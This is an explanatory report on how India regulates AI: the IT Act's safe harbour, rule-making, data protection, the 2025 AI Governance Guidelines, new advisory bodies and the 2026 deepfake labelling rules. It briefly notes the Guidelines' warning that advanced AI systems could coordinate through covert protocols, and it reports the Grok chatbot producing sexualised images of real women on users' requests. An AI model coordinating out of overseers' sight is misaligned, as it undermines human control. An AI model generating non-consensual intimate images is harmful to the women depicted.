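# India's October 2026 plan for an AI regulation consultation paper

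## How India governs AI without an AI law

On 8 October 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, said the government would publish a consultation paper on regulating artificial intelligence within 30 days, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). A consultation paper invites public comment on issues or proposals and has no legal force, though Vaishnaw said this one would form the basis of India's AI regulations. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the ministry had missed its deadline and attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models.

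India has no general statute on AI. Most of the law that applies to AI services comes from the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) and the rules under it, which the government wrote for websites and social networks and has since extended to AI. A privacy law, only partly in force, covers personal data. Regulators in some industries add their own requirements.

### Who makes the rules

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy. It administers the IT Act and writes most of the rules under it. It would also draft any AI bill, which Parliament would have to pass. Earlier in 2026, MeitY set up the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), which coordinates AI policy across ministries and sector regulators.

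Sector regulators have their own powers under separate statutes. The Reserve Bank of India supervises banks, other lenders and payment firms; the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) supervises brokers, funds and exchanges. Either can set binding rules for the firms it supervises without waiting for MeitY. In February 2025, for example, SEBI amended its regulations to make these firms solely responsible for the output of any AI tool they use, whether they built it or bought it. The Reserve Bank has so far taken a softer approach to AI specifically. A committee it appointed published a framework with 26 non-binding recommendations in August 2025. But older outsourcing rules already cover some AI. Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes obligations in banking, telecoms and insurance that require supplier contracts to cover audit rights, incident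 reporting and limits on subcontracting, and notes that these expectations extend to model updates and embedded AI components.

A sector regulator can oversee a bank that runs a chatbot, but it can reach the company that trained the underlying model only indirectly, through the bank's contract with that company. It has no authority over a chatbot that people use for homework or companionship.

India's Constitution gives the national Parliament power over communications and any subject not listed in the Constitution, and gives the states power over police and public order. A general AI law would therefore almost certainly be national, but state police would investigate many of the offences under it. Section 90 of the IT Act lets state governments make rules, but mainly about how their own offices handle electronic filings and payments.

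### The IT Act and safe harbour

The IT Act began as a law for electronic commerce. Nyaykosh's *The Information Technology Act, 2000*, an online summary, lists its main functions as giving legal recognition to electronic records and signatures, regulating intermediaries, and defining cyber offences and their penalties. The Act defines an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of someone else, or provides a service for that record. The definition covers internet providers, search engines, online marketplaces and social networks.

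Suppose a user posts a fake video that defames a neighbour, and the neighbour sues the social network as well as the user. The network's answer is section 79, the "safe harbour", under which an intermediary is not liable for information that third parties put on its service. The protection comes with conditions, which Indian Kanoon's *Section 79 in The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000) reproduces in full:

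- The intermediary must be passive in one of two senses. Either its function is limited to providing access to a system that carries or stores other people's information, or it does not start the transmission, choose the receiver, or select or modify the content.
- It must observe "due diligence" and follow the guidelines that the central government prescribes.
- It must not have conspired in, aided or induced the unlawful act.
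- Once it has actual knowledge of unlawful material, or a government notice about it, it must quickly remove the material or disable access to it.

The Supreme Court narrowed the last condition in 2015, in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*. It held that "actual knowledge" requires a court order or a government notification, so a complaint from the neighbour alone does not end the protection.

The due diligence condition gives the government most of its leverage, because the government defines due diligence in the IT Rules of 2021. Under Rule 7, quoted in itlaw.in's *IT Rules 2021*, an intermediary that fails to observe the Rules loses the protection of section 79(1) and becomes liable to punishment under any law in force.

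The new Rules required large social networks to appoint a chief compliance officer, a contact person for the police and a grievance officer, all resident in India. The government told the Delhi High Court that, as of 1 July 2021, Twitter had left all three roles vacant and no longer listed a physical contact address on its website, according to Zee Business' *Twitter losing immunity due to non-compliance of IT Rules*. In a filing dated 5 July, the ministry argued that Twitter had therefore lost its immunity, the first time the government had officially taken that position, according to BusinessLIVE's *Twitter loses immunity in India* (2021). Twitter already faced several lawsuits over material posted by users, including one about child sexual abuse material and another about an allegedly manipulated video of a hate crime, as JURIST's *India government* (2021) reported. Without safe harbour,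 Twitter would have had to defend each case on its merits. It filled the roles, and on 10 August the government told the court that Twitter was, on the face of it, in compliance, according to Business Today's *Twitter in compliance with 2021 IT Rules, Centre tells Delhi HC* (2021).

The ministry's filing was an argument in a lawsuit. Safe harbour is a defence that a platform raises when someone sues or prosecutes it, and the court hearing that case decides whether the defence holds. Even if the defence fails, the other side must still prove the offence. The threat of losing safe harbour still worked on Twitter, because a company with millions of Indian users cannot easily estimate the risk of being held liable for everything they post.

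Generative AI fits this scheme badly. A social network carries what its users write, but a chatbot composes its own answers, which are hard to call third-party information. In July 2026, a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries, and whether the government would issue guidelines separating AI systems that give access to other people's content from those that generate their own. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that the IT Act is technology-neutral and that the answer depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), a news agency report. This leaves the courts to decide case by case. A chatbot company that is not an intermediary has no safe harbour, but it is also not bound by the due-diligence duties that apply to intermediaries.

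### Acts, rules and advisories

An Act is a law that both Houses of Parliament have passed, and only Parliament can amend it. Rules fill in the details of an Act, and the government makes them under a power the Act grants. PRS Legislative Research's *Regarding IT Rules* gives the usual reason for this arrangement, which is that rules allow a quick response to changing circumstances, while amending the Act could take Parliament a long time.

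Section 87 of the IT Act gives the central government the power to make rules under the Act (Indian Kanoon, *Section 87 in The Information Technology Act, 2000*, 2000). The government makes a rule by publishing a notification in the official gazette, and must then lay it before each House of Parliament for thirty days of sitting. If both Houses agree to change or annul the rule, it then has effect only in the changed form, or not at all, but anything the government already did under it stays valid. Rules therefore take effect without Parliament's approval. Parliament can only change or annul them afterwards, and because both Houses must agree, a government with a majority in the Lok Sabha is unlikely to have its rules overturned.

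MeitY used this power to issue the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, generally called the IT Rules, on 25 February 2021. They replaced a shorter set from 2011. Some press reports, including Business Standard's account of the October announcement, call them the "Rules of 2022", but 2022 is the year of an amendment. MeitY administers the part on intermediaries, and the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting administers the part on digital news and streaming services, as MeitY's *FAQ Intermediary Rules 2021* explains.

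The government amended the Rules in 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026, according to Chambers and Partners' *Government Notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* (2026). The 2026 amendment, which added duties on labelling and removing AI-made content, took less than five months. MeitY published a draft in October 2025, notified the final text on 10 February 2026 and brought it into force ten days later.

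Courts are the stronger check because they can strike down a rule that goes beyond its parent Act or violates constitutional rights. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down the part of the 2023 amendment that would have let a government unit label online content about the government's business as false.

MeitY also issues advisories, guidelines and standard procedures, which rank below the rules and require neither a gazette notification nor any role for Parliament. Until now no rule has tied a platform's safe harbour to following them, and platforms could contest or delay without consequence, as ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) pointed out. A draft amendment that MeitY put out for comment on 30 March 2026 would make compliance with the ministry's directions part of due diligence, so MeitY could add a duty for platforms by issuing an advisory. In August an official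 said that MeitY might notify this portion separately from the rest of the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

Some changes cannot be made through rules. In November 2026, officials were considering whether to withdraw safe harbour from social networks that use algorithms to rank or promote posts, and to keep it for services that only carry messages between users. This plan would change section 79 itself, so it would require an amendment to the Act. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) described the talks as preliminary and quoted an official who expected them to take some time.

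### The data protection law

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act) is India's privacy law. It covers personal data in digital form and applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in India. A company needs a person's consent to process their data, unless one of a short list of "legitimate uses" applies. It must explain what it wants the data for, keep it secure, report breaches and delete what it no longer needs. People can ask to see, correct or erase their data, and a parent must consent for anyone under 18. The Act also lets the government restrict transfers of data to particular countries. Fines run up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees). The most useful exception for AI developers covers personal data that people have made public themselves, which leaves much of the text and images on the open web outside the Act.

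Little of India's data protection law binds companies yet. In November 2025 the government brought into force the law's definitions, the provisions that create a Data Protection Board to hear cases, the power to make rules, and an amendment that limits the release of personal information under India's freedom of information law. At the time, it scheduled the registration of "consent managers", services through which people can give and withdraw consent, for November 2026. Nearly everything else, including the duties of companies and the rights of individuals, was to take effect in May 2027. Until those provisions start, an older clause of the IT Act and rules from 2011 continue to govern how companies secure sensitive data such as passwords and medical records.

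### From consultation paper to law

A ministry can begin with a draft bill instead of a consultation paper. When a ministry does consult, it tends to allow about a month for comments and then extend the deadline. MeitY moved the deadline for comments on its report on AI governance guidelines from 27 January to 27 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology closes consultation* (2025). The department that handles copyright allowed 30 days from 9 December 2025 for comments on its paper about AI training and then added another 30, according to BestMediaInfo's *DPIIT pushes deadline for AI and copyright feedback to February 6*.

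The next stage is a draft bill, which falls under the Pre-Legislative Consultation Policy of 2014. Under this policy, which also covers rules, a ministry should publish the draft, or at least its main elements, for a minimum of 30 days. It should include a plain explanation, the reasons for the law and an estimate of its effects on fundamental rights and livelihoods. Afterwards, it should publish a summary of the comments. But the policy is the government's instruction to its own ministries, and a ministry can skip consultation if it considers it infeasible or undesirable and records its reasons in its note to the cabinet.

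After a ministry drafts a bill, the Law Ministry checks it, other ministries comment, and the cabinet approves it. The bill then goes to Parliament, where either House may send it to a committee. It becomes an Act once both Houses pass it and the President assents. The officials who write the first draft control very little of this process. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reports that MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, was asked in July 2026 about the timing of an AI law. He said the ministry could prepare draft legislation but that he could not comment on when it would come out.

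The DPDP Act went through every stage, some of them twice, because the government withdrew its first bill in August 2022 and started again.

| Step | Compulsory? | Dates for the DPDP Act |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation paper | No | White paper by an expert committee, November 2017 |
| Draft bill open for comment | Expected, but a ministry can waive it | First draft July 2018; second draft 18 November 2022, with comments until 2 January 2023 |
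| Cabinet approval | Yes | First bill December 2019; second bill 5 July 2023 |
| Introduction in Parliament | Yes | First bill 11 December 2019; second bill 3 August 2023 |
| Study by a committee | No | First bill, two years; second bill, none |
| Passage by both Houses | Yes | 7 and 9 August 2023 |
| President's assent | Yes | 11 August 2023 |
| Commencement | Yes, on dates the government chooses | First provisions November 2025; main duties due May 2027 |

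Parliament acted quickly on the second attempt, the 2023 bill, which received assent eight days after it was introduced and less than nine months after the draft was published. The long delays came during the first attempt and after assent. An Act of this kind cannot work without rules, and the government did not publish draft rules until January 2025.

That wait is legal because an Act usually lets the government choose when it takes effect. Section 1(3) of Parliament of India's *Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000) let the government set different dates for different provisions. The IT Act received assent on 9 June 2000 and commenced on 17 October, a little over four months later, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *The Information Technology Act, 2000*. The first provisions of the DPDP Act took 27 months to commence.

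## From "no law needed" to voluntary guidelines, 2023 to early 2026

In April 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Lok Sabha member Shyam Singh Yadav asked whether the government meant to regulate AI. Vaishnaw replied in writing on 5 April that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth" of AI in India, as Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth* reported. He acknowledged ethical risks, but said government agencies had started work on standards for responsible AI. He went no further because the ministry saw AI as a strategic area for growth, according to Lokmat Times' *Not considering law to regulate AI growth in country* (2023). But a few days earlier, Sridhar Vembu, who ran the software company Zoho, had written to the government to ask for immediate regulation, as Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI* noted.

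Two months later the ministry indicated that it would regulate AI through a Digital India Act meant to replace the IT Act. Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023) called this a U-turn. The bill has not reached Parliament.

### The permission advisory of March 2024

In an advisory dated 1 March 2024, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), MeitY complained that platforms were neglecting their duties under the IT Rules. The ministry told them to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested, according to The Hitavada's *'Seek nod before launching AI models in India'* (2024). Platforms also had to label such models and report back on what they had done. The advisory came shortly after a controversy over how Google's Gemini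 chatbot answered questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

Start-ups immediately objected that the requirement could stop their products from launching and would favour big companies that can afford compliance staff, according to Nachiappan (2024) in *India's Nimble AI Approach*. The advisory did not define "under-tested" or "unreliable", or explain how a company should apply for permission or what would happen if it launched without it. The text made no exception for start-ups, but on 4 March the junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that they were exempt and that only large platforms needed permission, according to Outlook Business' *AI Advisory Applicable on Big Platforms, Not on Start-Ups*.

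Chandrasekhar also defended the idea, writing in a post quoted by The Wire that seeking permission, labelling a model and getting users' consent was an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue. A warning label might well help a company in court. Permission offers less protection, because nothing in section 79 of the IT Act protects a platform on the ground that the ministry approved its model.

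On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), a note by the law firm JSA, reports that the new version dropped both the permission requirement and the status report. A platform could now release an untested model as long as it told users that the output might be unreliable, for instance through a pop-up. But the second advisory went further than the first in applying to every intermediary and platform, large or small, and in asking them to make deepfakes traceable to any user who had altered them as well as to their original creator. JSA doubted that either advisory was enforceable, since the ministry had not made clear which legal provision it was relying on.

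The episode lasted two weeks, but it was the only time in these years that the government asked companies to get approval before release. India's AI guidelines later advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary.

### From the subcommittee's report to the Guidelines

Those experts traced their mandate to 2023, when the government set up an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood. The group formed a subcommittee on AI governance. The subcommittee's report came out on 6 January 2025, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines With Deliberate Focus On Enabling Innovation* (2025). The subcommittee wanted ministries and regulators to coordinate through a single group, with a technical secretariat to advise them and a database of AI incidents to show what was going wrong. It preferred voluntary commitments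 by industry to a new law.

More than 2,500 submissions arrived in response. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a drafting committee, led by Balaraman Ravindran, to review them. Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, had also served on the subcommittee. The other members included ministry officials, a technology lawyer, a policy researcher and the co-founder of a software think tank. The committee changed the January text substantially, according to LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025).

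MeitY released the resulting *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November 2025. Some reports, including several from October 2026, wrongly date them to 2026, possibly because the government promoted them again just before India hosted an AI summit that February. Its press office, the Press Information Bureau (2026), issued a backgrounder on the Guidelines on 15 February.

### Seven principles

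The committee took its principles, which it called sutras, from the report on AI in finance that a Reserve Bank committee had published three months earlier, and reworded them to fit every sector:

- Trust is the foundation. People will not adopt AI at scale unless they trust the technology, the companies that build it and the institutions that supervise it.
- People first. Humans should keep final control over AI systems as far as possible.
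- Innovation over restraint. Other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution.
- Fairness and equity. Developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate, particularly against marginalised communities.
- Accountability. Responsibility should depend on what a company does in the supply chain, how much harm it could cause and what care it was obliged to take.
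- Understandable by design. Users and regulators should get clear explanations of how a system works, to the extent that this is technically feasible.
- Safety, resilience and sustainability. Systems should detect anomalies and give early warning of harm, and developers should use energy and computing power sparingly.

The third principle attracted the most attention, and some coverage made it sound stronger than it is. It favours release only when the arguments on both sides are otherwise equal, and it does not help a regulator decide how much risk a given benefit can justify.

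### Six areas of recommendations

Two of the six areas, infrastructure and capacity building, deal more with spreading AI than with controlling it. The committee recommended wider access to data and subsidised computing power, tax rebates and loans for small firms that adopt AI, and training for officials, police and the public. It included these measures in a governance document because it counted education and investment as forms of governance, and because some safety work depends on them. For example, a developer cannot check whether a model treats Indian users fairly without test data that represents them.

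Under policy and regulation, the committee argued that existing laws already cover many of the harms associated with AI. Someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person can be prosecuted under the IT Act and the criminal code. A company that exaggerates what its AI product can do can face action under the Consumer Protection Act, 2019. The committee therefore concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at this stage, "given the current assessment of risks".

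One entry in the committee's table of harms and laws shows the limits of the argument. For discrimination by AI hiring tools, the committee listed four statutes, which deal with disability, transgender people, wages and offences against certain castes and tribes. India has no general law against discrimination by private employers, so these statutes protect some job applicants but not others, such as someone a tool rejects because of religion. A human recruiter could exploit the same gap, but a tool that many employers buy would repeat its bias at all of them.

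The Guidelines oppose a single AI statute, but they do call for legislation. The committee wanted an urgent review of existing statutes, and gave the example of the law that bans prenatal sex determination, which may not cover AI models that could identify the sex of a foetus from a medical image. It wanted Parliament to amend the IT Act to say how the law classifies AI developers, deployers and users, and it thought safe harbour would probably not protect many systems that generate or modify content. It also favoured changing copyright law to let developers train models on protected works, with safeguards for the owners.

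The committee sorted AI risks into six groups: malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and threats to national security. It recommended classifying risk based on evidence of harm in India, but little such evidence exists. To collect more, it proposed a national database of AI incidents, fed by smaller databases that regulators could run. Companies would report their own failures in confidence and without fear of penalties.

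Most of the safeguards are voluntary. Companies would adopt codes of practice, technical standards and audits, and the government would reward them with certificates, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials with some legal immunity). Low-risk products might need only a transparency report and a way for people to complain, while AI used in health or finance might need more. The committee expected regulators to make some of these measures binding as the industry matured. It also recommended technical controls built into systems and human oversight at critical decision points. It suggested automatic circuit breakers where software acts too fast for a person to intervene, as in high-speed share trading.

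The committee took loss of control more seriously than the label "hands-off" suggests. It noted that autonomous AI agents might require a rethink of current approaches to governance, and warned that advanced systems could coordinate through covert protocols. It proposed monitoring standards, audit trails and human checks, but did not propose mandatory testing of frontier models (the most capable available) before their release in India.

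### Liability and the action plan

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that reads scans, and the tool misses a tumour. The patient could blame the company that trained the underlying model, the firm that adapted it for hospitals, or the hospital itself. Under the "graded" liability the committee favoured, each one's responsibility would depend on its function, the level of risk it could have anticipated and the care it took. A hospital that ignored the supplier's warnings would bear more blame than one that had checked the tool on its own patients.

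The committee did not turn this into a rule that a court could apply. It set no shares of liability or presumptions, and it did not say who must prove what when nobody can explain the model's error. It also discussed a proposal from the Reserve Bank's committee that regulators should tolerate a first or one-off failure by an AI system, since these systems can go wrong despite reasonable precautions. The drafting committee left enforcement strategy to each regulator and reminded them that the rule of law is paramount.

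The committee relied on pressure from competitors, published test results, outside audits and questioning by parliamentary committees to deal with companies that ignore voluntary commitments. It added that MeitY might publish a schedule for complying with these measures over the next 9 to 12 months, a period that ended in early November 2026.

The action plan gives the order of the work but no dates. In the short term, the government would create the new institutions, develop the risk framework, look for gaps in the law, settle liability and prepare the incident database. In the medium term, it would publish common standards, amend laws where necessary, open the database and try out sandboxes. In the long term, it would introduce new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities".

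### What the government told Parliament

Ministers and officials adopted the committee's reasoning. S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, told an industry meeting on 16 December 2025 that the government would avoid new AI laws unless they were "absolutely necessary", because India already had many laws and new ones could hold back innovation, according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025).

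Three days later Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, gave the same position to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house. According to the official release, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), he said that a new "horizontal" law, covering every sector, was not required at this stage. He also confirmed that the Guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies with legal powers, and rely instead on the IT Act, the DPDP Act and sector regulations.

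The release's headline is hard to reconcile with that description, because non-binding guidelines cannot prohibit anyone from deploying a system. Any restrictions on high-risk systems in India come from sector regulators or general laws, and predate the Guidelines.

### The Economic Survey and the summit

The Economic Survey 2025-26, the finance ministry's annual review of the economy, published in January 2026, made an economic case for moving slowly on regulation. Its chapter *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India* proposed letting firms experiment and then scale up, with binding obligations only where the risks and the imbalances of power are greatest. It argued that India lacks the capital, computing power and energy to compete with the largest AI developers, and should put its resources into cheaper systems for particular sectors. On this view, rules borrowed from rich countries would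 not suit India's AI industry.

The same economists worried about AI's effect on jobs in a country with abundant labour, and they looked to the United States for early signs. Using data from March 2016 to July 2025, they found that after December 2022 employment in American professional, business and information services grew less for a given rise in output than it had before. They found no similar shift in the rest of the private sector. They cautioned that this did not prove AI was the cause, but it led them to argue that India should pace the adoption of AI so that displaced workers have time to find other jobs. That requires a public body to decide where AI should be adopted first.

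India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in a series of international meetings that began in Britain in 2023. The drafting committee had urged the government to produce tangible results there. More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the voluntary New Delhi Declaration, which supports wider access to AI resources and a shared collection of safety tools and benchmarks. Separately, leading AI companies promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their models and to test them in more languages. India made a diplomatic commitment to cooperate on the declaration's projects, but did not undertake to pass a law or to test models before release, so the summit did not change the domestic policy set out in the Guidelines.

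### The bodies that now exist

The committee had recommended a small, permanent AI Governance Group to set policy across government, with a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) to advise it and the AI Safety Institute to handle the technical work. MeitY set up the group as the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) on 13 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group* (2026). The ministry ordered the creation of the TPEC on the same day. The addition of "Economic" to the group's name reflects the Survey's concern with jobs.

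| Body | What the committee proposed | What the government created |
|---|---|---|
| Governance group | Principal Scientific Adviser as chair; members from the home and foreign ministries and from regulators such as the Reserve Bank and SEBI | AIGEG: IT minister as chair, ten members, no home or foreign ministry and no regulators |
| TPEC | Specialists in AI research, engineering, law, public administration and national security | MeitY's secretary as chair, two academics and representatives of three industry associations |
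| AI Safety Institute | Testing, research, draft standards and advice to regulators | Announced in January 2025 under the IndiaAI Mission; no power to compel companies |

Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* (2026) lists AIGEG's members from the official notification. They include the chief economic adviser, the top civil servants for telecoms, economic affairs and science, and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat. The group is supposed to coordinate policy, identify gaps in the law and assess in advance how AI will affect employment. It must also sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", depending on whether the data, skills and legal framework are ready and whether workers can adjust. A use that the group defers might lose government funding even if no law forbids it.

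Almost immediately, Nadkarni pointed out in an April 2026 opinion column, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, that the telecoms, competition, banking, securities and data protection regulators had no seat on AIGEG, which raised doubts about how comprehensive the arrangement was. The Guidelines rely on these same regulators for enforcement. AIGEG can still consult them, and a smaller group may decide faster, but regulators are more likely to enforce a policy they helped to write.

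The TPEC has a narrower membership than the committee had in mind. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) lists as outside members two academics, Ravindran and IIT Gandhinagar director Rajat Moona, and representatives of software companies, the data security industry and hardware makers. The TPEC has no seat reserved for consumer groups, civil society, or a specialist in law or national security. Unlike industry, the people whom AI might harm therefore depend on officials and academics to raise their concerns.

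Neither AIGEG nor the TPEC appears to have publicised a meeting or a decision, and early reports dealt with plans. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that, two weeks after the announcement, officials expected AIGEG to focus funding on a few uses of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education and to look for measurable results within 12 to 18 months.

The AI Safety Institute is older than the Guidelines and works as a hub, with universities and other partners doing much of the research. Its parent government programme, the IndiaAI Mission, funds projects on detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and removing the effects of data that models should not have been trained on. The drafting committee wanted the institute to test AI systems, write draft standards and represent India in the international network of such institutes. But no law requires developers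 to give the institute access to their models, so it can test an unreleased system only with the developer's consent.

### The case for a light approach, and the gaps

The best argument for waiting is that a statute might not have protected anyone sooner. The main duties of the DPDP Act will take effect almost four years after it received assent. A general AI law drafted in 2023 would have been designed around that year's chatbots, and Parliament might have had to amend it before it was fully in force. Most of the harms that had reached Indian courts and police stations, such as fraud and fake sexual images, were already illegal. Victims lacked enforcement, and passing a new Act does not train police to trace deepfakes. The March 2024 advisory also showed that a vague duty can frighten small companies without making any model safer. Voluntary measures are easier to correct, and regulators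 can learn from them which requirements work before they become compulsory.

This argument is stronger for misuse by individuals than for the conduct of AI companies. Existing laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt, and they require the victim to know what happened. A job applicant rejected by a screening tool may never learn that software made the decision. Voluntary codes attract companies that already care about their reputation, and a developer that sees no commercial use for a certificate has little reason to get one. Sector regulators have too little power over model developers to make up for these weaknesses. The incident database was meant to reveal such problems, but it too depends on companies choosing to report them.

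Officials replied that the policy had always allowed for change. When the Guidelines came out, Krishnan promised that the government would "not be found wanting" if legislation became necessary, according to a news report that Singit reposted. The government soon made some duties binding without a new Act, by amending the IT Rules in February 2026 to cover deepfakes. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* calls these India's first binding obligations specific to AI. The amendment is good evidence that the government could act quickly on content, but weaker evidence that it could do the same on models, because the obligations apply only to intermediaries and the IT Rules are poorly suited to requiring a developer to test a system or report a dangerous failure.

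By the spring of 2026 some officials agreed with the critics. One told Aryan that AI posed different challenges from those of internet companies, and that its developers must be held accountable under Indian law. Senior officials expected AIGEG to push for a single legal framework covering every company that offers AI tools in India, including the developers of language models. The Free Press Journal's *Time to think of dedicated law to regulate AI* reported that Krishnan, who had argued in December for using existing laws, later said they might no longer be enough. The drafting committee had based its advice on the risks it saw in 2025. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported that Vaishnaw said on 23 October 2026 that those risks had crossed a threshold and that a law was now needed.

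## The deepfake rules India already has

India's binding rules on AI deal mainly with deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video that AI has made or altered to show something that did not happen. India took more than two years to introduce these rules.

### How deepfakes became the main target

In November 2023 a video that appeared to show the actor Rashmika Mandanna stepping into a lift spread across Indian social media. Someone had put Mandanna's face on a clip of Zara Patel, a British-Indian influencer. Fakes of other film stars followed within weeks, and Prime Minister Modi warned publicly about the technology. Vaishnaw met the large platforms on 23 November and promised new regulations soon, but the ministry issued only advisories until October 2025. The police acted sooner, arresting a man in January 2024 who, they said, had made the Mandanna video to gain followers for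 a fan page.

Platforms already had to remove nude, sexual or "artificially morphed" images of a person within 24 hours of a complaint, according to an answer given in the Rajya Sabha (2024). However, victims had to find the images first, and copies could spread widely within a day.

During the 2024 general election, fake videos showed the actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticising Modi and asking people to vote for the opposition Congress party. Both actors complained to the police. In May 2024 the Election Commission told parties to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning about them, a deadline that MeitY later adopted for platforms. There is little evidence that deepfakes changed many votes. The researchers Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard collected WhatsApp messages from several hundred users in Uttar Pradesh in late 2023, and found AI-made content in only about 1%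 of the most widely forwarded ones. The share could be higher now, because they collected the messages before the campaign and before today's much better video generators.

Deepfake fraud has had more clearly identifiable victims. In July 2023 a retired man in Kozhikode, Kerala, sent ₹40,000 to someone who looked and sounded like a former colleague on a video call. In April 2024 the National Stock Exchange warned investors about fake videos in which its chief executive appeared to recommend shares.

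India has no good official count of deepfakes. The national crime statistics do not list them separately, and the home ministry's figure for money lost to cyber fraud, about ₹22,845 crore (228 billion rupees) in 2024, adds up complaints about every kind of online fraud. Three other figures each measure a different part of the problem:

- The security company McAfee surveyed about 1,000 Indian adults online in 2023. Of these, 47% said that they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Respondents may not have been able to tell a cloned voice from a human impostor, and McAfee sells protection against scams.
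- The Rati Foundation, a charity that runs a helpline for online abuse, reported with the technology group Tattle in November 2025 that roughly a tenth of its several hundred cases involved AI-made or digitally altered images. These are people who sought help, so the share says little about how common such abuse is in the population.
- X told the government in January 2026 that it had blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts after a dispute over its chatbot, Grok. This is a count of what one company removed.

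The helpline cases also show a weakness in how officials have described the harm. MeitY wrote in a reply to the Lok Sabha that "deepfakes are misinformation powered by AI". But a woman whose classmates share a fake nude picture of her is harmed even if they all know it is fake.

### The dispute over Grok

Around New Year 2026, X users found they could ask Grok, under a woman's photograph, to reply publicly with an altered image of her in a bikini or less clothing. Priyanka Chaturvedi, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, complained to Vaishnaw. On 2 January MeitY ordered X to remove the unlawful images, review Grok's technical safeguards and report back within 72 hours, or risk losing its safe harbour.

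X received a short extension, and the ministry found its first reply inadequate. On 11 January officials said that X had admitted its lapses, removed the content counted above and promised to follow Indian law. A few days later X said that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Regulators in several other countries were also pressing the company by then, so the change cannot be credited to India alone.

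No one has published a reliable figure for Indian victims. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images worldwide in 11 days. The group classified a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result, but did not determine which images lacked consent or where the people in them lived.

The ministry's legal threat did not fit the facts well, because safe harbour covers only other people's information and X's own system had composed and posted the pictures. X could have argued that the user who typed the request was the real author, and the ministry could have replied that X never had safe harbour for Grok's output. The company gave way before any court had to decide the question, and a month later the new rules imposed separate duties on platforms that offer such tools.

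### What counts as synthetic

The amendment went through two versions. Under the draft of 22 October 2025, "synthetically generated information" meant any information that a computer had created or altered so that it reasonably appeared authentic or true. A photograph with corrected colours could have met this definition. The Takshashila Institution's *Meity's yet another definitional stretch* (2025) objected that the ministry habitually defines terms too broadly, which widens a rule's reach and gives some parties too much power.

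The final text, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), sets narrower conditions. The content must be audio, visual or both, and it must have been artificially or algorithmically created or altered with a computer so that it appears real. It must also depict a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to find indistinguishable from a real one. A photorealistic clip of a minister giving a speech that never took place meets these conditions, but a cartoon of the same speech does not.

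The ministry made the definition longer, but it covers less because most of the added words are conditions or exceptions. The rights magazine SabrangIndia reports that the definition became narrower, whereas SpicyIP's *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* (2026) says that the ministry "significantly expanded" it. Some content needs a label even though it misrepresents nobody, such as a realistic AI video that a shop owner makes of herself advertising her own shop. SabrangIndia therefore goes too far in reporting that only content that misrepresents someone needs a label.

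The ministry exempted three kinds of work:

- Routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction, noise reduction, transcription or compression, provided that it does not materially change the meaning.
- Good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, teaching materials and research, including hypothetical or illustrative content, provided that the result is not a false document or record.
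- Use of computers solely to improve accessibility, quality, translation or searchability, without altering any material part of the original.

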